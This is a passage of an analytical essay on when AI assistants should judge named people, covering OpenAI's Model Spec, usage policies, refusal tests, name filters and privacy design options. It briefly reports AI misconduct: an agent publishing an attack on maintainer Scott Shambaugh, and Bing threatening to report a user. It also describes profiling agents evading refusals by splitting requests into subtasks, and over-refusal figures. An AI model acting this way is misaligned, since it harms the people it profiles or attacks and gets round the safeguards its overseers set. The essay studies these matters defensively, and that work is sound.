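4. Users lose little if the assistant refuses.

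The first premise has good support, since personality traits, values and beliefs were the least accurate part of the profiles in Chen and colleagues' main test. But people are poor judges of character too, and a refusal doesn't stop the landlord from judging the applicant, perhaps by accent. If the assistant judges badly but still better than he does, refusing makes the outcome worse.

That objection needs evidence that the assistant does better, and nobody can collect it for words like "untrustworthy", which have no agreed right answers. The objection is stronger for a defined prediction. A company can measure whether tenants pay their rent, and a tool it had tested on this might well beat a landlord's instinct. The first premise therefore supports refusing to give vague verdicts on character much more strongly than it supports refusing every assessment.

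The second premise concerns secrecy, which existed before AI assistants. When an employer phones a candidate's old boss, the candidate never hears what the boss said. But the boss has worked with the candidate, whereas the assistant may have read about the wrong person. Telling people that they have been looked up would remove the secrecy and give them a chance to correct mistakes. A letting agency could do this easily, and data protection law often requires it to. A private user who asks about a blind date won't notify him, though, and might be in danger if she did.

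The third premise is that a shared assistant concentrates errors on fewer people. Suppose five landlords assess an applicant independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that she is untrustworthy. The chance that all five do so is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same assistant and it gives them all the same verdict, the chance is 1 in 10. The average number of wrong verdicts per applicant is 0.5 in both cases, but an applicant whom the shared assistant wrongly judges untrustworthy can't rent from any of the five.

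One can reply that landlords aren't independent either, since many of them share the same prejudices. Providers also can't update landlords, while a single fix could correct an assistant's mistake in every later conversation. This is an advantage of software, but someone has to discover the mistake first, and a person who never sees the verdict can't report it. The third premise is therefore much stronger if the second is true, but weaker where a model gives different answers to the same question, as many do.

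I find no such rescue for the fourth premise when the user is the weaker party.

A landlord loses little when an assistant won't rate an applicant, because her payslips are better evidence. A tenant who wants to know whether a landlord keeps deposits unfairly has no similar records to check and can't afford an investigator. Someone who reads slowly or knows nothing about building work may also need an assessment more than a list of facts. A model trained to avoid verdicts may start refusing harmless questions that resemble requests for one.

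Together, the premises justify refusing to rate people's character, especially for a business that is deciding what those people get, but they don't justify withholding relevant facts. An assistant that gives facts instead of a judgment still has to choose them fairly.

### Five hard cases

A strict ban on judging people would stop an assistant from telling a voter whether the mayor has kept her promises, although holding the mayor to account is part of the voter's role. The assistant can compare each promise with the result. If she said the city would build 400 homes and it built 310, the voter can decide whether that counts as failure. Whether she is a good mayor is harder to answer, because it depends on what the voter values, and Buyl and colleagues found that different models favour different politicians. An assistant used by millions of voters does better to give the best case for and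 against her, with sources, than to give them all the same verdict.

A homeowner asks an assistant whether a contractor has a licence. Refusing would be a mistake, since public licence registers exist for customers to check. The licence number also makes it easy to rule out a namesake. If the assistant finds no entry, it should say only that it found none, because the contractor may be registered under a company name.

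Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether the man she is about to meet has a history of violence. A report about someone with the same name could make an innocent man look violent, while finding nothing could falsely reassure her, since much violence never reaches a court or a newspaper. The assistant can look for published court reports, explain which details match him and which don't, and warn her that a clean search proves little. It shouldn't pronounce him safe or dangerous. Clare's Law lets people in England and Wales ask the police about a partner's history of abuse. The police are better able to confirm his identity, though a man she hasn't met yet may not count as a partner. The assistant can also suggest precautions that don't depend on his past, such as meeting in a public place and telling a friend where she is going.

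If she asked for his home address instead, the assistant should refuse, because a stalker could tell the same story.

When a user asks "What do you think of me?", the person being judged sees the answer and can dispute it. But consent doesn't make a judgment accurate or kind, as Bing's answer to von Hagen's similar question shows. Newer assistants are more likely to flatter, since memory profiles made several models more sycophantic. A reasonable answer would describe what the user has written in the conversation, such as an apology before every question, without guessing at their character. The assistant also shouldn't search for a name just because the user typed it, since it could be someone else's.

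A man asks the assistant whether a woman he met online is a scammer, and shows it messages in which she asks him to pay her hospital bill with gift cards. A vague refusal could cost him his savings. The assistant can tell him firmly that the messages follow a common pattern of fraud and that he shouldn't pay. It doesn't need to judge the woman whose name and photograph appear in the profile, and doing so would be reckless because fraudsters often use a stranger's identity.

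### Public role, consent and stakes

None of these three tests settles every case. A public role makes it fair to examine how someone does that job, but not their medical history. Having a public role is also a poor test for people who became known against their will, such as Scott Shambaugh, who was a volunteer software maintainer before an agent attacked him.

Consent works well when people ask about themselves. It can't be the general test, since a dishonest contractor would simply withhold it.

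High stakes can be a reason to answer or to refuse, depending on whose stakes one counts. They are more useful for deciding how much care to take. The assistant can warn about the gift cards at once, because a false alarm would do little harm and the man can easily check the warning. It needs to be much surer that a report is about the right person before accusing anyone of violence.

Under a workable rule, the assistant would first establish what the user has to decide, and then whether it can help by assessing a message, a licence or a record in office. If it can, it doesn't need to judge the person's character. This works least well for the woman's date, because she wants to know whether the man himself is dangerous.

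### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, told them not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an early 2025 version, barred models from giving detailed instructions for violating someone's privacy but encouraged them to answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully.

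OpenAI (2025) placed the privacy rule at "root" level in the October 2025 version, where neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override it. Whether information is private depends partly on context. A model should give a user the office phone number of Toronto's mayor, but not her personal mobile number. It should also list estate agents in a Texas town with their contact details, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation.

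Another example comes close to a rule against compiling profiles. A user who wants to propose a business partnership asks for a list of every employee at a company called Acme, with home addresses, social security numbers and credit card details. The model should decline to share these and suggest a better way to approach the company. OpenAI marks two other answers as violations: a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that," and a plan to collect names from LinkedIn, guess the email addresses and look up homes on a property map.

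OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception to its limits on sensitive content, so a woman who needs her violent ex-husband's address for a court application would get the same refusal as a stalker. That is hard on her, but a model can't distinguish her from a stalker, while her lawyer or the court can.

Material that users supply themselves is an exception. If someone uploads an alumni directory, the model should turn it into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, because the user already has the data. That reasoning wouldn't cover a landlord who pasted in 50 applications to have them sorted into "safe" and "risky", because the labels would be new information to him. He might still argue that the sorting is allowed, since "classifying" is one of the permitted tasks.

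The privacy rule covers information about people but not verdicts on them. The closest rule is "Don't engage in abuse", under which models should avoid gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity towards individuals. If a user complains that a colleague types slowly, the model should sympathise without mocking the colleague. Users can override this rule, so a balding professor who asks for a "roast" should get one. A polite note calling an applicant "high risk", written at a landlord's request, would probably break neither rule.

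OpenAI lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the mistakes its models might make. It suggests only general remedies, such as avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. Its guidance is clearer about acting without being asked. When a user reports that somebody is hanging around outside their home at night, the model should advise them to call the emergency services. OpenAI marks an answer in which the model contacts the police itself as overstepping. By that standard, Bing's threat to report von Hagen was wrong regardless of what he had done.

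### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) says that an update on 18 August 2026 dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and models' descriptions of their own abilities. A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports new sections on context, people's own choices and social norms. The model may now take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. A voter might think this allows them to ask the model to judge the mayor.

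OpenAI's updated Model Spec gives private information more prominence in its description of what root-level rules are for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers this a bad change because the new description puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm, though he sees the two versions as similar overall. He also points to a new note that the model shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the task. Without this restriction, an agent that isn't allowed to compile a profile could pass the job to another agent.

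The most relevant new material in OpenAI's Model Spec concerns memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model shouldn't use something about a user merely because it is available, and should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. If users ask how it used such context, it should answer fully and correctly. The revision also adopts contextual integrity by name. In its example, a user who has told the model that she is pregnant later wants a message to her colleagues about changing the restaurant (Loupia, *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, 2026), and the model must not reveal the pregnancy.

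Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. That criticism seems to apply to the pregnancy example, since hardly anyone would defend telling the colleagues. A landlord asking the model for its opinion of an applicant would have been a better test.

KIberblick describes another example from the revision that applies to the case of the suspected scammer. An agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. That change is suspicious whoever the supplier is, so the agent can respond to it without accusing anyone. All of this describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

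### Anthropic's constitution and the usage policies

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than on rules. It includes individual privacy among many values that Claude should weigh, and treats assuming bad intent on thin evidence as a fault. Claude should also be honest and considerate towards people it deals with on someone else's behalf, such as the other side in a negotiation, which would help the flat-hunter when she asks about viewing times. The constitution has no specific rule against giving a verdict on a named person, so Claude would have to use its judgment on the landlord's question.

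Providers' usage policies, which bind customers, do contain rules on judging people. Anthropic's 2025 policy barred customers from scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. It also barred automating important decisions about housing or jobs without human review. Google's policy has also required human supervision of automated decisions in such areas when they could seriously harm people's rights.

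A letting agency that scored tenants by their old posts would have risked breaking all three policies. Anthropic's wording was mainly aimed at secrecy and would have allowed the scores if the agency told applicants about them, while OpenAI's prohibited the evaluation itself. Both policies depend on the provider discovering the violation, after which the agency may lose its account. An assistant that refuses doesn't write the assessment in the first place.

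### Refusals in practice

The evidence on how assistants apply such rules is thin, and most of it concerns private details. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American non-profit, describes a December 2025 test in which writers at the technology site Futurism gave xAI's Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. With very little resistance, Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them and current work addresses for four others. It attributed some addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data.

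Sherman then asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four refused. This is weak evidence that they differ from Grok, because he named nobody, so no assistant could have supplied the address. He also reports only one such request to each.

When Sherman followed up by asking Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find an address, both described the kinds of places to look. Gemini also named particular companies, which ChatGPT did only after a further question. Sherman finds this troubling, though he acknowledges that a search engine would turn up the same companies, and he holds the data brokers responsible for selling the addresses. Even a refusal that includes directions adds some effort and delay. Determined users can often get around refusals, though, so a provider shouldn't rely on them alone.

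How often a model refuses in one product is weak evidence of how often it will refuse in another. In Chen and colleagues' profiling tests, GPT-4o often refused when it ran inside their agent but never when it ran as an ordinary chatbot.

Assistants can also fail by refusing too much. XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, includes 50 about public figures or fictional characters that look like invasions of privacy. In the original 2023 tests, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the full set outright. Newer models behave differently, and the questions don't test whether a model will judge someone. Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. Claude Opus refused more questions from less educated non-native speakers, so a rule meant to stop an assistant from judging people could lead it to treat some of them worse.

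### Blocks on particular names

The bluntest kind of refusal is a filter that stops an answer whenever a certain name appears. The filter can run outside the model, checking the text against a list as the model generates it. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. ChatGPT also broke off at the names of Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard law professor who tried the dashboard.

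Unlike training, which only makes a false accusation less likely, a filter like this stops every answer that contains the exact name. But it doesn't stop answers that describe the person without naming them, and it blocks corrections and lists of the person's books along with accusations. A teacher who asked ChatGPT to sort a class list with a David Mayer on it would have run into the same error.

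The blocks also drew attention to the people whose names were blocked. Users speculated about who David Mayer was and what he might be hiding, when the cause was a faulty tool. Someone who asks a provider to block their name may look suspicious when the assistant refuses to discuss them.

Blocking the name "Anna Berg" to protect one Anna Berg who is looking for a flat would also hide any other Anna Berg who runs a business and wants customers to find her. People who share the name have no say in the decision to block it.

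## Design options short of refusal

A name filter hides everything about a person to stop one false statement. Narrower options let the assistant answer but control when it searches for people, how it checks what it finds, how it words a judgment, and who sees the judgment before anyone acts on it. Researchers have tested only a few of these options, and some failed almost completely.

### Before a search

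The simplest option is for an assistant not to look up the people it talks to unless somebody asks. A provider can enforce this in the search software, so that it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Before each search, the software compares the query with the names, email addresses and account handles of the people in the conversation. If one appears, the search runs only if the user has asked about that person. When Anna Berg enquires about a flat, the assistant would answer from the agency's calendar and never retrieve the newspaper report.

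A rule against unrequested name searches prevents the assistant from confusing Berg with a namesake, and it keeps Berg's name from the search company. The rule has no drawback for an assistant that arranges viewings, but one that handles payments might miss a public warning about a known swindler. The provider can check whether the rule works by counting the unrequested name searches in its logs.

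Blocking searches doesn't affect what a model learned in training, and Claude recognised Kelsey Piper's writing without any search. The words "unless somebody asks" also mean that the rule only prevents searches an assistant would start on its own initiative. If the agency has told its assistant to find out whatever might help the landlord, it has asked for every search on every applicant.

A notice of the search, which data protection law already requires of the agency, would protect Berg more. A notice takes one sentence, but it is unsuitable where secrecy protects someone, such as the woman checking on her date. People would also stop reading notices if an assistant announced every search, so it should announce only searches about a person.

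### While the assistant compiles a profile

If a search goes ahead, the software can require evidence that a page is about the right person before adding anything from it to the profile. By the formula for Berg's conviction, with 49 namesakes, the conviction is at least 99% likely to be hers only if each namesake has less than about a 1 in 4,850 chance of matching the same details. Suppose one namesake in ten lives in her city and one in 50 was born in her year. If these details are independent, one namesake in 500 would match on both, which gives a 91% chance that the conviction is hers. A matching occupation, if also independent and shared by one namesake in 20, would raise that to 99.5%.

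Few web pages give that many details, so a strict check discards many true facts along with the false ones. The agency would also have to ask Berg for her year of birth and occupation. There is some evidence that better checks help. In the customer-service tests, a more complete customer lookup led to far fewer changes to the wrong account. But IcebergExplorer, the profiling agent built by Chen and colleagues, discarded pages it couldn't confidently match, and about 7% of its facts were still wrong with the best of the four models.

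The assistant can also attach a date and a link to each claim. Software can then open the link and confirm that the page exists and contains the cited passage. This catches invented addresses but not misreadings of a real passage. Dates help a reader discount old information, such as a debt from 1998. The checks make answers slower and longer, and the links lead the reader to personal details that the answer left out.

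A limit on combining sources addresses a different harm, which is that a profile can reveal things no single page does, such as the volunteer's commute and family home. An assistant checking a contractor could read the licence register without combining it with his holiday photographs and running routes. This applies contextual integrity directly, because the assistant uses only sources from the setting the question belongs to. However, journalists and fraud investigators combine sources for good reasons, and a fixed limit would hinder them and is also hard to enforce.

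### Tests of defences against profiling

Chen and colleagues tested a defence that a provider could introduce immediately. They wrote a system prompt that told the model to refuse privacy-related tasks. A system prompt is standing instructions that a model reads before each request. They then ran IcebergExplorer on four models with this prompt and measured how often the prompt blocked each of four stages: scoring search results, extracting passages, updating the profile and reasoning about the whole.

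In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and stage, the prompt blocked nothing. The exception was GPT-4o at the reasoning stage, where the prompt blocked 6.88% of attempts. That figure may be too high, because garbled output that the agent couldn't read also counted as a success for the defence.

Their explanation is that the agent never directly requests a file on someone. It prompts a model to rate a search result for relevance or update a list, which look like ordinary office tasks. Google's deep research tool, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused every request for a complete profile, while the same model inside IcebergExplorer refused 3%. Safeguards that block a request for a complete profile can therefore fail when the request is split into smaller tasks.

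A provider might do better by monitoring the whole sequence, for example by flagging an account that searches for one name 40 times and keeps a growing list of facts about it. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. Such monitoring would itself reduce customers' privacy, because the provider would have to watch them more closely. Their result is evidence against one prompt on models from 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't show whether training would work better.

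The researchers also tested a defense that individuals could use, which was to plant text on their own pages. One version told the model to ignore its task, another contained made-up facts, and a third did both. Each of the first two affected Gemini in 0.23% of attempts, the third never did, and none of them affected the other models. Made-up facts would have a serious drawback even if they worked, because an employer might believe them.

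Auditing was more useful. Chen and colleagues gave volunteers a report of what the agent had found and where. Three-quarters of the volunteers discovered information published without their consent, and all of them felt that they couldn't control it. The researchers helped some of them send erasure requests with the links as evidence, and publishers removed the original pages and copies. Someone working without expert help might have less success. Because an audit tool can also be used to profile others, its provider would have to make sure that people could use it only on themselves.

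The suggestions for publishers are untested. Chen and colleagues propose that websites remove hidden data from photographs and documents, stop linking people's profiles automatically, and use initials where a full name isn't necessary. Removing hidden data is easy but may achieve little. Only seven of the 49 images the agent collected in one set of runs still contained details such as the camera model or location, and 15 of 49 PDF files included the names of their author and the software that produced them. Initials would hide more, but a student who has won a prize may want employers to find the announcement.

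### At the verdict

An assistant can report its findings separately from its conclusions. The agency could give it a form with separate boxes for each finding, the details that connect the finding to the applicant, and any assessment. For Berg, the form would show a newspaper report of a fraud conviction, matched to her by name only. If the landlord saw only "risky tenant", they wouldn't know how weak that match was. The software could also reject any assessment that doesn't refer to a finding.

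The form doesn't stop the assistant from listing only discreditable facts. A landlord may also remember "fraud" and forget that the match was "name only". A finding that fails the identity check should therefore stay off the form, and so should any conviction that the law doesn't allow the agency to use.

Software can remove the author's name, school and web links before the model reads a piece of work, so that the model judges the work instead of the author. The experiments with user biographies support this approach, but Claude Fable 5.2's success at identifying who wrote anonymous peer reviews shows that removing a name doesn't guarantee anonymity. Writing in a second language also reveals something about its author. Another drawback is that an assistant that knows nothing about a pupil can't adapt its comments to a beginner.

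An assistant can easily state its uncertainty, but a landlord learns very little from "probably." If it says "About 50 people in the country have this name," he gets a reason for doubt that he can understand. The assistant often won't know that number, and it shouldn't invent a percentage instead. Models differ in how often they are confidently wrong, so a provider also needs to test its own model before showing users its stated confidence.

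### Before anyone acts

The agency could show Berg the note before the landlord sees it and give her a day to reply. She knows things no search can find, including that she has never been convicted of fraud. The landlord might lose another tenant during the delay. A dishonest applicant could also deny a true report, so the agency would still have to compare dates of birth, but it would do so before Berg lost the flat.

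A correction also has to reach everyone who received the mistake. If the software records each recipient, the agency can send the corrected note to all of them. The note is also Berg's evidence, so she should be able to get a copy before the agency deletes it.

An agent can save public statements as drafts and leave publication to a person. If the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had worked this way, its operator would have had to read the post or knowingly publish it unread. However, an agent with this restriction can't run a blog by itself.

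OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec has a related rule that its models need explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). A general instruction to blog often would presumably not be enough. The same revision let users override the rule, which nobody could do before.

Human review fails when the reviewer approves everything, as in the Uber case. An agency could test its reviewer by occasionally inserting a note with a deliberate mistake, such as a report about someone of the wrong age, and recording how often the reviewer catches it. It would have to remove these notes before they reach a landlord. Careful review is also slow, since 200 notes at five minutes each take nearly 17 hours. The agency could save time by reviewing only notes that might count against an applicant, though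 it would miss errors that favour an applicant.

### Memory controls

Most of the controls that providers now offer are for the assistant's own user. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compared five assistants in September. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok remember things from earlier conversations. Gemini does too if the user has a personal account and keeps the activity setting on. Perplexity lets people switch off memory separately from their search history. Claude's memory is on by default on every personal plan, including the free one.

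Users can also write standing instructions that apply to every chat, up to 1,500 characters on ChatGPT's free plan and 5,000 on its paid plans. These give users more control than automatic notes because users decide how to describe themselves.

ChatGPT's users can review, change and delete its saved memories, but they first need to know there is something to look for. In the data Dash and colleagues studied, 54% of participants had specially protected information in their memories, and 35% had health information.

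People can forget instructions they wrote themselves. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best new material then began to appear in other forms, and for months the tool left it out without showing an error. Illingworth found the cause by reading the memory file, and says that asking the tool about its rules would not have revealed it.

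Warning users before anything is saved could help more. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, which predicts what ChatGPT might remember from a message, alerts the user to sensitive conclusions and suggests a different wording. More than 94% of the reworded messages prevented the sensitive information from being linked to the user, while keeping a similar meaning. However, the predicted memories scored only about 60% for similarity to ChatGPT's real ones, so some warnings would be missing or mistaken. Another program also has to read each message before the user sends it.

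None of this helps Anna, whose friend has complained about her to a chatbot for months. KIberblick advises companies to keep other people's personal data out of memory entirely. That rule would be too strict for private users, since someone caring for their mother may want the assistant to remember her medicines. Notes about other people could instead expire after a set time unless the user renews them. The user could then keep the notes about medicines and let those about an old quarrel expire.

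### Guidance on context in the Model Spec

The October revision adds a subsection, "Consider context carefully", on conversations, memories, files and the results of searches and other tools. A model should weigh the benefit of using a piece of information against the risk that it is outdated, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. It shouldn't turn a single request into a permanent preference. According to KIberblick, an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.

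日本時事新聞 gives the example of a user who once asked ChatGPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake to place the order without comment, because that ignores the earlier request, or to refuse outright, because that gives the request too much weight. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait.

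The revision also addresses sycophancy, which stored profiles can increase. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the model shouldn't assume a user wants it to take a particular side just because it thinks they would like to hear that side.

OpenAI wants users never to have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. KIberblick suggests testing the new principles by asking the model why it personalised an answer, but a model's explanation of its own answer is unreliable. A user would learn more by asking the same question several times with memory on and several times with it off. The model also must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something without grounds.

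### Do models respect contextual integrity?

Researchers have built tests that measure whether models share information only where it belongs. In ConfAIde (2023), GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of the situations where people would have withheld it, and ChatGPT did so in 57%. PrivacyLens (2024) had models carry out tasks such as writing messages. Even when told to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 in about 39%. The models did better when asked whether sharing the information would be acceptable, so a model that can describe a norm may still break it while doing another task.

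A benchmark published in late 2025 tests whether models with memory share stored facts only where appropriate. Each invented user has more than 100 stored facts, some of which are necessary for a given task and others inappropriate. A user's illness might belong in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord. The worst model revealed 69% of the facts it should have withheld.

GPT-5 did far better on a single task, with a leak rate of 0.1%. But leaks accumulated with use, and the rate rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks. It reached about 25% when the researchers ran each request five times, because the model revealed different facts on different attempts. One answer without a leak is therefore weak evidence that an assistant won't leak information later.

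On the same benchmark, models that leaked less often were also less useful, because they left out facts that the task required. Telling them to be careful about privacy didn't solve this, because they tended to share everything or nothing. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may make finer distinctions.

A provider can rely less on the model's discretion by having separate software select a few relevant memories for each task, since the model can't reveal a stored fact it never receives. The selection may leave out something important, such as an allergy when the user books a restaurant, but a smaller memory doesn't necessarily make an assistant worse. Illingworth recounts an Anthropic test in which two models played the video game Pokémon Red. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine and won four. They were different models, so the number of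 files may not explain the result.

### Does showing people their profile mean keeping one?

On one view, it is safer for an assistant to forget people when the conversation ends than to give them a page where they can inspect their profile. The provider has to store a profile to show it later, and stored profiles can leak or companies can find new uses for them. The provider also has to confirm who is asking, which may mean collecting an identity document. In 2025 Willison described ChatGPT's chat-history memory as effectively a dossier on past conversations that affects every future one.

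Erasing the profile is the better choice when it has had no effect. But if the assistant has already sent its note to the landlord, erasing the profile won't change his impression of Berg, and she will have no record to correct. A hidden profile causes a similar problem for users. Illingworth's old instruction lasted for months because nobody could see its effects, and it was easy to fix once someone had read it.

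An assistant can also show a profile without storing it. The Llama 2 dashboard displayed estimates the model was already making, and it could have deleted them when the chat ended.

When an assistant sends its judgment of a user to someone else, the provider or deployer could keep a short record of what was sent, the sources used and who received it. The provider or deployer could delete the rest of the profile at once, and the record after the deadline for complaints. Berg could then challenge the note without the agency keeping everything its assistant had read about her. The record would still link her name to a fraud conviction until it was deleted, so the agency should limit who can open it.

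### Options and harms

The ratings in this table are estimates based on the evidence and arguments above. "Strong" means the option could prevent most cases of the harm if it worked as intended.

| Option | Wrong person | False or outdated facts | Unfair verdict | Unnoticed effects on the person | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lookup unless asked | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Missed warnings |
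| Notice of a search | Some | Some | Little | Strong | Loss of necessary secrecy |
| Identity check for each page | Strong | Little | Some | None | Lost facts, more data about the person |
| Date and link for each claim | Some | Strong for invented sources | Little | None | Slower, longer answers |
| Limit on combining sources | Some | Little | Some | Little | Hinders legitimate investigations |
| System prompt against profiling | Almost none in tests | Almost none in tests | Almost none in tests | None | Little, but false reassurance |
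| Facts separate from evaluation | Some | Some | Some | None | Readers may ignore the distinction |
| Name removed before judging work | Some | Some | Strong, if the text doesn't reveal the author | Some | Less personal help |
| Stated uncertainty | Some | Some | Some | None | Figures need testing |
| Chance to see and answer | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong | Delay, temporary records |
| Correction and deletion | Some | Some | Some | Little, unless the person knows | Possible loss of evidence |
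| Human review before action | Some | Some | Some | Little | Staff time, routine approval |
| Selecting memories for each task | None | Some | Some | Some | Missing relevant facts |
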